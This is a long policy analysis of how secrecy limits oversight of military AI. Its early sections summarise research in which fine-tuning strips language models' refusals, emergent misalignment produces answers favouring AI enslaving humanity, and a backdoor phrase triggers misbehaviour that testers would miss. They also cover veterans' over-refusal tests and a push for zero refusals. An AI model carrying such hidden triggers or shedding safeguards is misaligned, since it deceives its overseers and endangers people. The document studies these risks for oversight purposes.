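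Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards by accident, even when an organisation only wants a more useful model. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known early experiments in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, using OpenAI's public service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, then a leading commercial model. Before fine-tuning, the model gave fully harmful answers to about 2 per cent of 330 test requests. Fine-tuning on just ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, raised the rate to almost 90 per cent. Fine-tuning instead on a popular collection of harmless instructions raised it to roughly 30 per cent.

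GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and refusing harmful requests is only one part of safe behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a later version of which appeared in *Nature* in January 2026, reports a stranger effect. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not mention them. They then asked the model eight open questions unrelated to code. They classed about 20 per cent of its answers as misaligned, including suggestions that AI should enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

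In the training data for one comparison model, the user asked for the same flawed code to teach a class on security, and the effect disappeared. The code alone was therefore not enough to cause the misbehaviour, and its apparent purpose mattered. The team also trained a model to write flawed code only when a certain phrase appeared in the request. It gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present and seemed normal otherwise, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have passed it.

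Edward Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment more reliably in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. Up to 40 per cent of the answers were misaligned, and even very small models were affected. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues (2025), a team at OpenAI, found that further training on only a few hundred good examples was enough to restore normal behaviour. This helps only a team that knows something has gone wrong.

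It is uncertain how much of this applies to the military. Examples of flawed code and bad medical advice show an assistant quietly harming the person it is supposed to help, whereas military plans show it helping its user to harm somebody else, in a setting where that may be lawful. The result with the security class suggests that training on military plans need not make a model misbehave generally if the purpose is clear. The Pentagon would need to test this, because it extends a finding about code to warfare.

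The nearest public evidence comes from *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026), a study in which EdgeRunner AI tested 31 public models and three of its own. US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote 221 questions that a soldier might ask and that a model was likely to refuse. OpenAI's GPT 5.2 answered about 4 per cent of them, while Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus and xAI's Grok 4 each answered about 40 per cent. The veterans set out to provoke refusals, so these figures do not describe everyday use, but they help to explain why the Pentagon would ask for a model that refuses less.

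EdgeRunner's tests also show how much could have changed when the Pentagon moved its Maven work off Claude. Under Secretary Michael told Vincent that users liked the newer ChatGPT better and found Grok much faster. The military versions may refuse far less than the public ones EdgeRunner tested, but Michael did not say how they compare.

EdgeRunner's fine-tuning had almost no effect on refusals. The original gpt-oss-20b and the company's military version both refused 97 per cent of the veterans' questions. This contrasts with the early experiments on GPT-3.5, and it means that military training does not necessarily remove a model's safeguards. When the company then modified the model specifically to reduce refusals, the share of questions it answered rose from 3 per cent to about 70 per cent, while its scores on other military tasks fell by an average of only 2 per cent.

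That last figure should concern a reviewer, because a government tester who measured only performance on military tasks would see little change in the model, although its willingness to answer had changed completely. FitzGerald and colleagues regard this as progress, and argue that closed military models should reach zero refusals. But all the veterans' questions were meant to be legitimate, so the score doesn't show whether the model has learned to recognise proper military requests or will answer anything. To find out, a safety team would want a second set of questions that the model ought to refuse.

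All of these experiments are unclassified, and no public study measures how fine-tuning on classified military data changes a commercial model. Even EdgeRunner keeps its tests of military performance private for national security reasons, although members of the armed forces and civil servants can ask to audit them. A developer's safety researcher outside those groups could not check the 2 per cent figure.

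## When the government's own reviewers lack access

A developer has no general right to learn how the military uses or alters its model. The government does employ several kinds of reviewer who can demand classified information, partly so that programme staff are not the only people judging their own work. This power helps reviewers who know what to ask for, but it does little for those who have never heard of a modification, or who get the file but lack the time or training to understand it.

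The table covers special access programmes, where the restrictions are tightest. The entries on programme testers, lawyers and Congress follow the Air Force's *Special Access Programs* (2017), which applies Pentagon-wide rules to that service. Some details may have changed since then.

| Reviewer | Right of access | Who can delay or refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Programme testers | None of their own | The office that approves access to the programme |
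| Director of Operational Test and Evaluation | Any Pentagon records the director considers necessary (10 U.S.C. 139) | In practice, officials who do not mention a change; ultimately the Secretary of Defense, the director's superior |
| Lawyers | The Air Force's general counsel must have access to every programme in which the service takes part | Programme staff who do not submit a change for review |
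| Pentagon inspector general | The department's records, under the Inspector General Act | The Secretary, on national security grounds |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress | Records it needs for its audits (31 U.S.C. 716) | Agency heads; the President, for some intelligence records |
| Defence and intelligence committees | Programmes within each committee's role | The Secretary, by waiving the normal reports |

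### Testers, lawyers and inspectors

Programme testers are closest to the system but have the weakest claim to information about it. In the Air Force, one central office both approves access to special access programmes and creates their compartments. The policy limits access to the minimum number of people the mission requires. If the office later creates a new compartment, it can leave the tester off its access list.

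The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is much better placed, at least formally. Congress created the post in 1983 so that somebody outside the buying programme would judge whether weapons work in realistic conditions. But the director's staff have to get onto a programme's access list before they can read its test data. The director's authority to approve test plans mainly covers the largest weapons programmes and any others the director chooses to oversee. The AI prototype deals of July 2025 are probably too small to count among the largest, so the director would have to choose to oversee them.

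Lawyers have an unusually strong position. Pentagon policy requires a legal review when the department first buys an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon and again when somebody modifies it, and the Air Force's general counsel must keep enough lawyers to review all of the service's special access programmes. However, lawyers depend on engineers to explain what has changed. In the earlier example, a model presented old sensor readings as current when its database was slow. A lawyer who heard only that the new database gave the model better information about targets would have no reason to object.

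Inspectors general can investigate inside special access programmes too, but much of their work there concerns security. The Air Force's inspector general runs secure channels for reporting fraud and waste, organises polygraph tests and checks how contractors protect secrets. A programme could pass these checks while using a dangerous model. The Secretary of Defense can stop the Pentagon's own inspector general from carrying out an audit that would require access to sensitive operational plans, intelligence matters or certain other secrets. The inspector general must then inform Congress within 30 days, and the Secretary must give reasons, so a refusal leaves a record, unlike a modification that nobody reported.

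The Pentagon's Senior Intelligence Oversight Official has the most generous access rule. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported in *DoD: Intelligence Secrecy Must Yield to Internal Oversight* (2017) that a Pentagon directive of April 2017 gives this official "complete and unrestricted access" to information about the department's intelligence activities, regardless of compartment. Intelligence agency heads must let internal overseers speak to any employee, and may not punish staff or contractors who report something they reasonably believe to be unlawful or improper.

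An engineer who found the fault in the sensor database could use this route if the system belonged to an intelligence programme. The official could read the whole report, including the parts about Sensors and Strike. But the rule covers only intelligence work, and the official looks for breaches of law and policy, which a model's unintended errors might not involve. The FAS cautioned that outsiders cannot easily tell how well the arrangement works.

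### Auditors and Congress

GAO's auditors have reviewed military AI projects. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) described an October 2026 GAO report on Pentagon AI projects, including weapons for recognising targets and seeing through camouflage. Officials acknowledged that the projects did not always closely follow the department's AI guidelines. Six months earlier, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) had examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies, including the Pentagon.

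If an agency withholds a record, the head of GAO can demand that it explain why in writing within 20 days, and may eventually sue. The President can block a lawsuit over activities he has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. Even with full cooperation, an audit takes months and usually covers a sample of projects. It can show that a programme keeps poor records of changes to its systems, but it is unlikely to catch a particular change before soldiers use the system.

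Congress learns about special access programmes mainly through 10 U.S.C. 119. Every year the Secretary of Defense must send the four defence committees a report giving each programme's budget, major milestones and a brief description. A new programme cannot begin until 30 days after the committees are notified. The Secretary may leave information out of these reports if including it would harm national security, but must then give it to the chair and the senior minority member of each committee. Programmes under this exception are called "waived".

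The Air Force policy also covers the two intelligence committees and allows staff directors to know about waived programmes. At most 12 of the 535 members of Congress, two from each of six committees, can know about these programmes unless the Secretary or Deputy Secretary approves more. These 12 cannot consult other members who have a background in software. Their staff directors can advise them but were probably not hired for their knowledge of machine learning.

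Even for programmes that are not waived, the annual reports cover money and progress. A new database or a rewritten set of instructions may cost almost nothing and delay no milestone, so the Pentagon could comply fully with section 119 without mentioning either. A committee could ask about software changes in a briefing and use its considerable power over the budget if it dislikes the answer. But the Air Force's director of special programmes, and then the Pentagon's central office for such programmes, must approve presentations and discussions with Congress in advance. Staff who break the Air Force policy can lose their access. The policy preserves their legal rights to communicate with Congress and to report wrongdoing to an inspector general, so an engineer could lawfully bypass the approval process, but might be reluctant to do so.

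### What Directive 3000.09 requires after a modification

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, contains the most detailed public rules on modifying an AI weapon. The Pentagon issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

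Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. The Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary for policy must approve both times. The third approval comes from the under secretary for research before development and from the under secretary for acquisition before use. The main exceptions are supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by attacking objects such as incoming missiles, and systems that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment.

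A modified weapon needs fresh approval if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ enough to put it outside the earlier approval. Replacing the AI model in a weapon could easily meet that test. But the military department that owns the weapon is responsible for submitting it, so the department first judges whether the change is large enough. A working group that includes the test office, the AI office and the general counsel can advise on this, but only if the department asks, so a team that believes its change is minor, or wants it treated as minor, can proceed without consulting the group.

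The rules on retesting are broader and more useful. They also cover semi-autonomous weapons, and they require retesting after any change made since the first operational tests, to check that critical safety features still work. If the change gives the weapon a new "operating state", the test office can order further tests of its behaviour in that state. Before approving a weapon for use, the senior officials must also confirm that somebody is monitoring it for changes in "operational environment, data inputs, and use". This wording fits the earlier example, in which the new sensor database was a change in data inputs and ranking sites for attack was a change in use.

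The directive does not exclude special access programmes, so these duties should apply inside them. But it does not put the people who carry out the duties on any programme's access list. A programme can therefore truthfully report that it has a monitoring team even if that team can see only part of the programme.

A larger weakness is that the directive may not cover the system. It applies only to weapon systems, and software that ranks sites for an officer to choose from might count as an intelligence tool. If officials treated it as part of a weapon, the weapon would be semi-autonomous, because the officer still selects the target. It would then need retesting and a legal review, but not the senior officials' approval. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should count software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system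 in its own right. This would bring many more AI modifications under the directive and create a great deal of work for the reviewers.

A weapon can move from one category to another without new hardware. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can recognise and track targets on their own. In 2023 the company's chief executive said that an operator still had to decide whether each drone attacked. If a unit dropped that step, the same drone would become an autonomous weapon. Under the directive, commanders need approval to make such a change, but an outside tester who examined only the drone might not detect it.

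In urgent cases the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to limit these waivers and pointed out that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has also used armed drones. Congress has since required the Pentagon to tell the defence committees about each waiver within 30 days, including the reason, the weapon and the expected duration (*National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, reproduced by AGORA). The notice must be unclassified, though the Secretary may add a classified annex.

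Under the directive's wording, a waiver removes the senior review and its checks, but not the separate duties to retest the weapon and examine its legality. The new law does not help if officials decide that a modification needs no senior review, because they then have no waiver to report.

### The overdue revision

President Trump ordered an update to the directive in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June. The update was due within 90 days, by 3 September. As far as is publicly known, the Pentagon had not issued a new version by early December, and the January 2023 text was still the latest available. After the update, the Pentagon must review the directive every year.

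NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* noted that the existing directive has no specific protocols for testing AI. The directive requires "rigorous" tests but leaves others to decide what they should include and what result is good enough. An update could add these protocols and require programmes to tell the operational test office whenever they replace a model. The notification requirement would help reviewers more than another definition of autonomy.

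The White House's June memorandum directs agencies to ensure that no company can "materially modify" an AI system on which missions depend without the federal government's knowledge and approval. It does not require the government to tell a supplier or an independent tester about changes the government makes. It does call for "rigorous" testing and says that commanders and agency heads remain accountable for lawful use.

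It also promised a classified annex within the same 90 days. Some rules that reviewers must apply may therefore be secret, and a reviewer without access to the annex could approve a system that breaks them.

### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues that AI will make secret government activity much harder to oversee. In an article for Just Security, she compares national security decision-making to a black box because classification hides it from almost everyone outside. Many AI systems are also black boxes, since even their programmers generally cannot trace how they reach a recommendation. Deeks calls officials' secret use of such systems a "double black box", because the public cannot see decisions based on advice that the officials themselves cannot fully explain.

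She argues that secrecy encourages carelessness and groupthink even among conscientious officials, and that outsiders with different priorities are less likely to make the same mistakes. The Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, an extract from her 2025 book, describes several ways in which AI weakens these outsiders. A government lawyer may be unable to find out what data a contractor used to train a model, and so whether anyone obtained it illegally. Lawyers and policymakers lose influence to engineers, who choose which outcomes a system should favour. After an error, it may be hard to decide whether the developer, the integrator or the commander was at fault, and classification may prevent outsiders from learning even which agency was responsible.

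A defender of the existing system could reply that the government has overseen secret programmes for decades, and that lawyers, inspectors and committee members have learned about stealth aircraft and surveillance satellites without designing either. The rules support part of this reply. An Air Force lawyer may have fuller access to a special access programme than most of the people working on it, and the intelligence oversight official can access every compartment of the department's intelligence work. Deeks would rely on most of these people herself, so she mainly disputes how well they can do the job.

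Much traditional oversight consists of reading documents. An auditor can learn from a budget whether a satellite cost too much, and a lawyer can learn from an operations plan whether a strike would be legal. But an accurate description of an AI modification does not reliably reveal its effects. "We added a sensor database" can be true and complete without revealing that the model will present old positions as current when the database is slow. Somebody would have to test the modified system under the right conditions to discover that.

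This also suggests that the second black box is less of an obstacle than it sounds. A tester can measure how often a model misidentifies vehicles without knowing how it works inside. Investigators can also ask a model the same question a thousand times, which they cannot do with an officer. Some of Deeks's concerns would remain, because a test cannot show whether the training data was lawful, and an error rate does not justify a particular attack. But for safety, the strongest version of her argument is that AI increases the need for testing while secrecy reduces the number of people who can do it.

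The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 partly addresses this problem by requiring weapons to use technologies and data sources that "relevant personnel" can audit and explain, but it does not specify who those personnel are. A programme could count its own engineers as relevant but exclude an independent tester, and need-to-know rules would make that decision hard to challenge.

### Who is left to do the testing

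In May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth cut the operational test office from 94 staff to 46 (30 civilians, 15 members of the armed forces and one senior leader). He said that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work, and that the change would save more than $300 million a year. The director kept the legal right to see records but had about half as many staff to read them, at a time when the department was signing contracts with several AI companies.

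Hegseth's argument deserves some weight, since an office can repeat tests that the armed services have already run, and slow testing keeps useful equipment from soldiers. In December 2025, GAO also made 13 recommendations for updating the Pentagon's testing policies, partly to get weapons to troops faster (*Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities*, 2025). But faster testing requires people who can design the tests, and FAS warned in *What exactly does "all lawful use" of AI mean?* (2026) that the companies building frontier AI do not yet have mature methods of testing it for high-stakes national security work.

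Retesting AI systems after every change could quickly use up the available staff. As a rough example, if the Pentagon ran ten secret AI systems, and each received four new models and 12 new sets of instructions a year, there would be 160 changes to test. If each retest took two people two weeks, the work would take 640 person-weeks, or about 14 people working all year. That is nearly a third of the test office's reduced staff. All 14 people would still be needed, but some could come from the armed services, which run most operational tests themselves.

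Secrecy would increase the number of testers needed. Fourteen testers with access to all ten programmes could move to whichever was busiest. If each tester had access to only one programme, some would be idle while others fell behind, and every programme would need at least two. A programme with only one expert on language models would also have nobody to check that person's work. More staff and wider access are therefore partly interchangeable, although security officers would much prefer more staff.

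Expertise is also in short supply, and more staff or greater access to files won't necessarily provide it. Deeks quotes the staff of the National Security Commission on AI, an expert body that Congress created, who interviewed many officials who admitted they did not understand basic AI concepts. She also describes Congress, at least before mid-2023, as "woefully undereducated" about AI. Its committees have long struggled to understand technically complex programmes even after gaining access to them. Many officials have probably learned more since then because they now use AI at work, but using a chatbot does little to prepare them to judge whether a targeting model was tested adequately.

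A reviewer could miss the fault in the sensor database for any of three reasons. A reviewer without access to the Sensors compartment would not know about the database. A second might have access but also have 15 other changes to examine that month, and so check only that the model could read the data. A third might have access and plenty of time, but never think of slowing the database down to see what the model did. All three would have approved the same faulty system, but secrecy would explain only the first reviewer's mistake.

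Recent policy mostly addresses methods and expertise. The June memorandum gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies until early October 2026 to submit standard ways of testing AI for national security. It also requires the government to plan an AI test range if Congress provides the money. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, the annual defence law for 2026 also requires a standard framework for assessing the Pentagon's AI models and a committee of senior officials to set policy on advanced AI. A test range would let a reviewer try the slow database safely, but only if the programme had told the reviewer about the database.

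## What earlier secret programmes show about oversight

As far as is publicly known, no official body has investigated a failure of a commercial AI model on a classified network. The best evidence of what happens when secrecy keeps reviewers out comes from inquiries into older programmes. Three are unusually well documented: a naval attack aircraft, a set of weapons that testers found easy to hack, and a surveillance programme that began after the attacks of September 2001. None involved AI, and secrecy was never the only cause of their problems.

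### The A-12 attack aircraft

The A-12 was to be a stealthy bomber that could fly from aircraft carriers. In January 1988 the Navy contracted McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics to develop it, with the companies bearing any cost above $4.78 billion. The A-12 was a special access programme from the beginning, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991).

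A Pentagon office estimated the final cost of large contracts independently of the armed services. Its senior analyst, Wayne Abba, recalls in *The A-12 Cost Overrun* (2026) that the office could not carry out its routine oversight of the A-12 because the programme was so highly classified. The contractors sent the Navy the cost reports the office needed every month, and the Navy forwarded them every quarter to the Office of the Secretary of Defense. Abba's office was part of that organisation, but staff there held the reports under special access rules that shut his office out.

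In the office's basic method, analysts divide the planned cost of the work completed so far by its actual cost, then divide the budget for the whole job by that ratio to get a rough forecast of the final cost. In late 1990 the A-12's ratio was 0.71, meaning that each dollar spent had bought 71 cents' worth of planned work. The contract's target cost was $3.98 billion, so the method gives about $5.6 billion (3.98 ÷ 0.71), over $800 million above the ceiling. This assumes that the contractors' efficiency would stay the same. The Navy expected it to fall and forecast $7.5 billion.

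The office finally gained access through a review of four major aircraft, which Defense Secretary Dick Cheney ordered as the threat from the Soviet bloc receded. A senior official wanted the review to cover costs, and on 26 March 1990 the office's head, Gary Christle, saw the A-12 reports for the first time. Within two days he had concluded that the contract would exceed its ceiling by at least $1 billion. He told investigators that the evidence was easy to see.

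John Betti, the under secretary in charge of buying weapons, did not press the warning. He considered Christle very knowledgeable but "a new kid on the block" on the A-12, and relied instead on assurances from the Navy and the contractors. On 26 April Cheney told Congress that the programme would continue. On 31 May the Navy ordered six more aircraft for about $1.2 billion. The next day the contractors admitted that they would be late, could not absorb the overrun and could not meet parts of the specification. The Navy cancelled the contract on 7 January 1991, after paying $1.33 billion for six design and management reviews and $1.35 billion for work in progress, according to GAO's *Naval Aviation*. The resulting lawsuits lasted until 2014.

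However, people who did have access had raised the alarm before Christle.

| Date | Who warned | Forecast | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1989 | A Navy cost analyst | About $200 million over the ceiling | The programme manager gave his superiors a lower figure |
| October 1989 | The Pentagon comptroller's office | $500 million over and a year late | Officials withdrew the paper after the Navy Secretary and Betti disagreed with it |
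| March 1990 | Christle | At least $1 billion over | Briefers mentioned it to Cheney without stressing it |

The Navy's own inquiry concluded that the existing controls were good enough to reveal the problems, but that officials had not operated them properly. Before the failure, Congress had also required the Pentagon to send it standard acquisition reports on three secret programmes, including this one (Congressional Research Service, 1989).

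Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* (1991) lists excessive secrecy as one of four causes of the programme's failure, alongside protective Navy officials, a timid bureaucracy and over-optimistic contractors. Staff working for Defense Secretary Cheney and the Navy Secretary could not examine the project, and officials shared information orally instead of in writing. Some information was also withheld for reasons unrelated to classification. In May 1990, an admiral who knew of the contractors' doubts did not tell the Navy's head of acquisition about them because he had no solution to offer.

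Security rules also gave the contractors some control over their overseers. Cost estimators who visited General Dynamics in January 1990 had to hand over their notes for a security check. The company lost one set, then decided that it had contained nothing classified. The Inspector General accepted that the procedure seemed to follow the regulations, but objected to any arrangement that let a contractor control an overseer's work. The Inspector General also asked Cheney to look at oversight of special access programmes generally.

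The first clear signs of an overrun appeared in July 1989, so the access rules probably delayed an independent warning by about eight months. Earlier access might have changed nothing, given how officials treated the comptroller's office. But Betti would have found the billion-dollar forecast harder to dismiss in 1990 if it had come from an analyst who had followed the A-12 since 1988 rather than from a newcomer.

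### Weapon flaws that programmes could not share

GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) describes a different restriction, in which the Pentagon's testers had access and found the faults but could not always tell the people who needed to know. Between 2012 and 2017, they found serious weaknesses that hackers could exploit in nearly all the weapons under development that they tested. A two-person team got into one system in an hour and had full control within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds.

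Officials usually classified such weaknesses as Top Secret or higher once a weapon was in service. One programme's weapon exchanged data with many others. Its staff told GAO that the weapon was only as secure as the weakest of these, but that classification prevented them from learning the others' weaknesses. A group in the Office of the Secretary of Defense assessed weapons across the department but could not tell one programme about a specific flaw it had found in another. Some people who operated and defended the systems lacked the necessary clearance, and some Navy ships had nowhere to receive or store highly classified information.

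With this information, designers could have checked their own weapons for the same flaws, and programmes could have tested their connections to vulnerable systems. Even minor flaws matter because attackers can combine several of them into a serious attack, just as the sensor database and the ranking of strike sites in the earlier example became dangerous together. Experts told GAO that designers can repeat a flawed design in a new weapon if they never heard that it had caused trouble elsewhere.

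The evidence that classification blocked information is strong, because officials from most of the organisations that GAO interviewed, including the National Security Agency (NSA), described difficulties. The evidence that this caused harm is weaker, because GAO gives no example of a specific flaw that spread because of secrecy, though a real example would probably have been classified. The auditors relied on test reports and interviews, left out details that might identify a weapon, and submitted the text to the Pentagon for a security review before publication.

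Programmes also failed to fix flaws they knew about. One had corrected only 1 of the 20 weaknesses found in an earlier test, and the next team of testers used the same weaknesses to take control of the system. Officials blamed the contractor. Until about 2014 the Pentagon had given little priority to protecting weapons from hackers, and programme offices tried to avoid the tests. Experienced testers often left for companies that paid far more. Testers also had little time with the systems; one team had only 41 hours.

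Secrecy directly limited some tests. Security concerns prevented one team from attacking a weapon through classified networks. In another case the obstacle was commercial, because the weapon used the contractor's corporate network, which the testers were not allowed to attack.

GAO accepted that a foreign government would find the flaws very useful and that hackers had repeatedly stolen information from defence contractors. It did not argue for publishing details of the flaws or sharing them with everyone who had a clearance. The Pentagon had put protecting the information ahead of sharing it, "perhaps because the stakes are so high", in the auditors' words. That may have been right for some flaws, but it is harder to defend when another weapon is connected to the vulnerable system, because that weapon's staff cannot protect it properly without knowing the system's flaws.

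### One lawyer for a surveillance programme

In October 2001 President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept certain international communications without a court order if one party appeared to belong to al-Qaeda or an allied group. The authorisation also covered other activities that the government kept secret for longer. Bush renewed it about every 45 days until early 2007. Congress later ordered a review by the inspectors general who investigate the Justice and Defense Departments, the CIA, the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Their *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009) explains how the White House restricted access to the programme.

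Bush personally decided whether to admit anyone who was not helping to run the programme, according to Alberto Gonzales, then the White House's chief lawyer. From October 2001 to May 2003, John Yoo was the only lawyer admitted from the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department that advises the government on what the law allows. Nobody told Yoo's supervisor, Jay Bybee, about the programme. Attorney General John Ashcroft knew of it and asked the White House to admit his deputy and his chief of staff, but the White House did not admit them.

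The office's lawyers normally check each other's opinions rigorously, and its head is supposed to know about all of them. Yoo's work had no such check. He argued that Congress had not clearly meant its 1978 law on foreign intelligence surveillance to restrict the President's power over national security. But he didn't mention the law's section on war, which allows surveillance without a warrant for only 15 days after Congress declares war. He also left out a leading Supreme Court case on the President's wartime powers, and he described some of the NSA's activities inaccurately.

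Other people then relied on his work. Ashcroft certified each renewal, and wrote in 2004 that he had done so under a false impression of what some of the activities involved. The NSA's director, Michael Hayden, had taken Ashcroft's signature as assurance that the programme was lawful. So although the NSA had its own lawyers, it depended partly on a review by one man, who had described its work incorrectly.

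The errors came to light because Yoo changed jobs. The White House chose Patrick Philbin to replace him as adviser on the programme, and Philbin persuaded it to give Jack Goldsmith, the new head of the Office of Legal Counsel, access as well. Both soon found serious problems. In March 2004 Gonzales and the President's chief of staff visited Ashcroft in intensive care to ask for his approval. He refused, and Bush renewed the programme without the Justice Department's agreement. Several senior officials, including the director of the FBI, prepared to resign. On 17 March Bush changed some of the activities and stopped others. The public learned of the programme from *The New York Times* in December 2005.

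The Justice Department's inspector general concluded that the White House's strict control of access to the programme had undermined the department's ability to perform its legal role. Of the three cases, this is the most direct official finding that restricted access damaged a review. Because of the same restrictions, no lawyer responsible for prosecuting terrorists knew of the programme until mid-2004, so the people best able to judge whether the department owed defendants any of the evidence could not do so.

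Personal choices mattered too. The inspector general thought Ashcroft was responsible for getting more lawyers onto the case, but could not establish how hard he had tried, because Ashcroft declined an interview. Yoo, who did not give an interview either, was known for his work on presidential power in wartime, and a larger group of lawyers with similar views might have approved the same opinion. NSA lawyers who knew about the programme supported it. But the colleagues who found the errors also served in the administration and wanted to keep as much of the programme as they could. In their 108-page replacement opinion, they set out a new legal basis for intercepting al-Qaeda's communications.

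### Secret projects that worked

The F-117, Lockheed's stealth attack aircraft, is the usual example of a secret project that went well. Lockheed won the contract in November 1978 and flew the aircraft in June 1981. It entered service in October 1983, five years before the Air Force publicly acknowledged it, and bombed heavily defended targets in Baghdad in 1991. The A-12 was also a stealth attack aircraft developed under tight secrecy, so secrecy alone can't explain why one succeeded and the other failed.

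Lockheed had already flown two small prototypes, which showed that the design could evade radar before both crashed. The A-12's makers had too little experience with the advanced composite materials it needed. A Pentagon analyst quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine believed they withheld useful technology from each other because they were competing to build a different fighter. Their fixed-price contract also left little room for unexpected problems.

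Kelly Johnson, who founded the Lockheed division that built the F-117, wrote rules for running secret projects. The rules kept outsiders away but required a monthly review of costs, including the projected cost of finishing the job. A small team that reports its problems honestly may need less outside review, and every additional reviewer takes up some of its time.

The F-117 was a success, but a later check found that the people who built and flew it had overestimated how well it worked. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Air Force claimed that about 80 per cent of the aircraft's bombs had hit their targets. In 1997, Congress's auditors put the figure at between 41 and 60 per cent.

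Some official findings also suggest that review can work under tight secrecy. The NSA's inspector general examined a sample of the surveillance programme's targeting files, checked whether the evidence supported each decision, and found no intentional misuse. NSA directors gave members of Congress and their staff 17 briefings before the newspaper reports, and Hayden said that no member had ever suggested stopping the programme. This is evidence of internal control, but the NSA's reviewers mainly checked whether staff followed the President's authorisation, and the errors were in the legal case for the authorisation itself.

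Of these inquiries, the Navy's came closest to concluding that special access did no harm, since it found that the A-12 already had adequate controls. But according to Abba, it also recommended that the Pentagon "resolve any shortfalls in oversight due to security requirements".

### How far the cases apply to AI

Christle needed only two days because contractors reported their costs in a standard form and he could compare them with those of earlier aircraft at the same stage. AI reviewers have no such record of how military models usually behave after a change. They would have to run the modified system and, as the slow database example showed, might need to guess which conditions to test.

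The A-12 also changed slowly. Christle gained access 26 months after the Navy signed the contract, and the reports still described the same aircraft. At the pace the Pentagon now wants for new AI models, the integrator could have replaced the model several times before a reviewer gained access that late. The reviewer might then be unable to reproduce the original failure unless somebody had kept the old version and its settings.

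Betti's reason for discounting Christle applies almost unchanged to AI. A developer's safety researcher who gains access only after an incident will know the model well but almost nothing about the military operation. An officer who trusts the system could dismiss the researcher as a newcomer, just when their knowledge would be most useful.

The weapons GAO examined are the closest technical match to defence AI, since they were also software-heavy and connected to one another. Blocking information between programmes could do even more harm with AI, because many of them may be running the same commercial model. If the model outputs a made-up position when a database is slow in one system, it may well do so in the others. But unlike a weak password, which is a fault in any weapon, a model's fault may appear only with certain instructions and data. Staff warned by another programme would know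 what to test, but not whether their own system was affected.

Frequent changes would also leave less time for testing. Officials on one weapon programme told GAO that they were supposed to install security patches within 21 days, although fully testing a patch could take months. An AI programme with a new model every few months could repeatedly face the same choice between running an old version with known faults and a new one that nobody has finished testing.

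The surveillance case applies most directly to lawyers who must approve a military use of AI. They could make Ashcroft's mistake if a programme gave them an incomplete description and secrecy excluded colleagues who would have noticed the omission. The case is a weaker guide to technical review, because Philbin and Goldsmith could find the missing wartime section just by reading the law.

CIA analysts wrote the threat assessments that were used to justify each renewal of the surveillance programme, but at first they did not know what the assessments were for. They could judge the terrorist threat, but not whether it justified this kind of surveillance. A developer that tests a model without knowing its military use is in much the same position.

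The surveillance programme's authority expired about every 45 days unless somebody renewed it, which gave the programme one advantage over most AI systems. The renewals failed to expose the errors for more than two years, but they meant that the White House needed an answer from the new lawyers by a set date. A change to a model's instructions usually has no expiry date, so a reviewer who later has doubts may have no obvious occasion to raise them.

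### Why the published cases may mislead

Investigators choose cases because something went wrong. Nobody orders an inquiry into a secret programme that finished on time, and officials may keep its success secret to protect the technology. Failures that nobody notices also go uninvestigated.

The public record could give a misleading failure rate for secret programmes. Suppose that of 100 such programmes, 80 succeed, 10 fail and are found out, and 10 fail without anyone noticing. Officials publish inquiries into three of the known failures and publicise three of the 90 apparent successes, so half of the six programmes the public sees are failures. Officials with access to all the records would count 10 failures in 100, but the true number is 20. If officials publicised 27 apparent successes instead of three, the public would see a failure rate of 10 per cent, although the programmes themselves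 had not changed.

The three cases therefore don't show how often secrecy damages oversight, or that secret programmes fail more often than open ones. Abba describes cost overruns as a recurring problem across defence programmes, often discovered too late to act on. Measuring the effect of secrecy would require comparing similar programmes with and without tight access rules, and the records needed are mostly classified.

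The cases are better evidence of how restricted access can cause a failure. Christle found the overrun in reports the Pentagon already had, and Philbin and Goldsmith found the errors in opinions that had been on file for up to two years. In both cases, the problems came to light when new people read the same material. None of them gained access because anyone suspected these particular problems. Christle's access came from a general review of aircraft and Philbin's from a colleague's departure, which makes it less likely that officials had simply called in an expert to confirm what they already knew. GAO's evidence includes no case in which a new reader gained access and found the fault, so it supports a weaker conclusion about causation.

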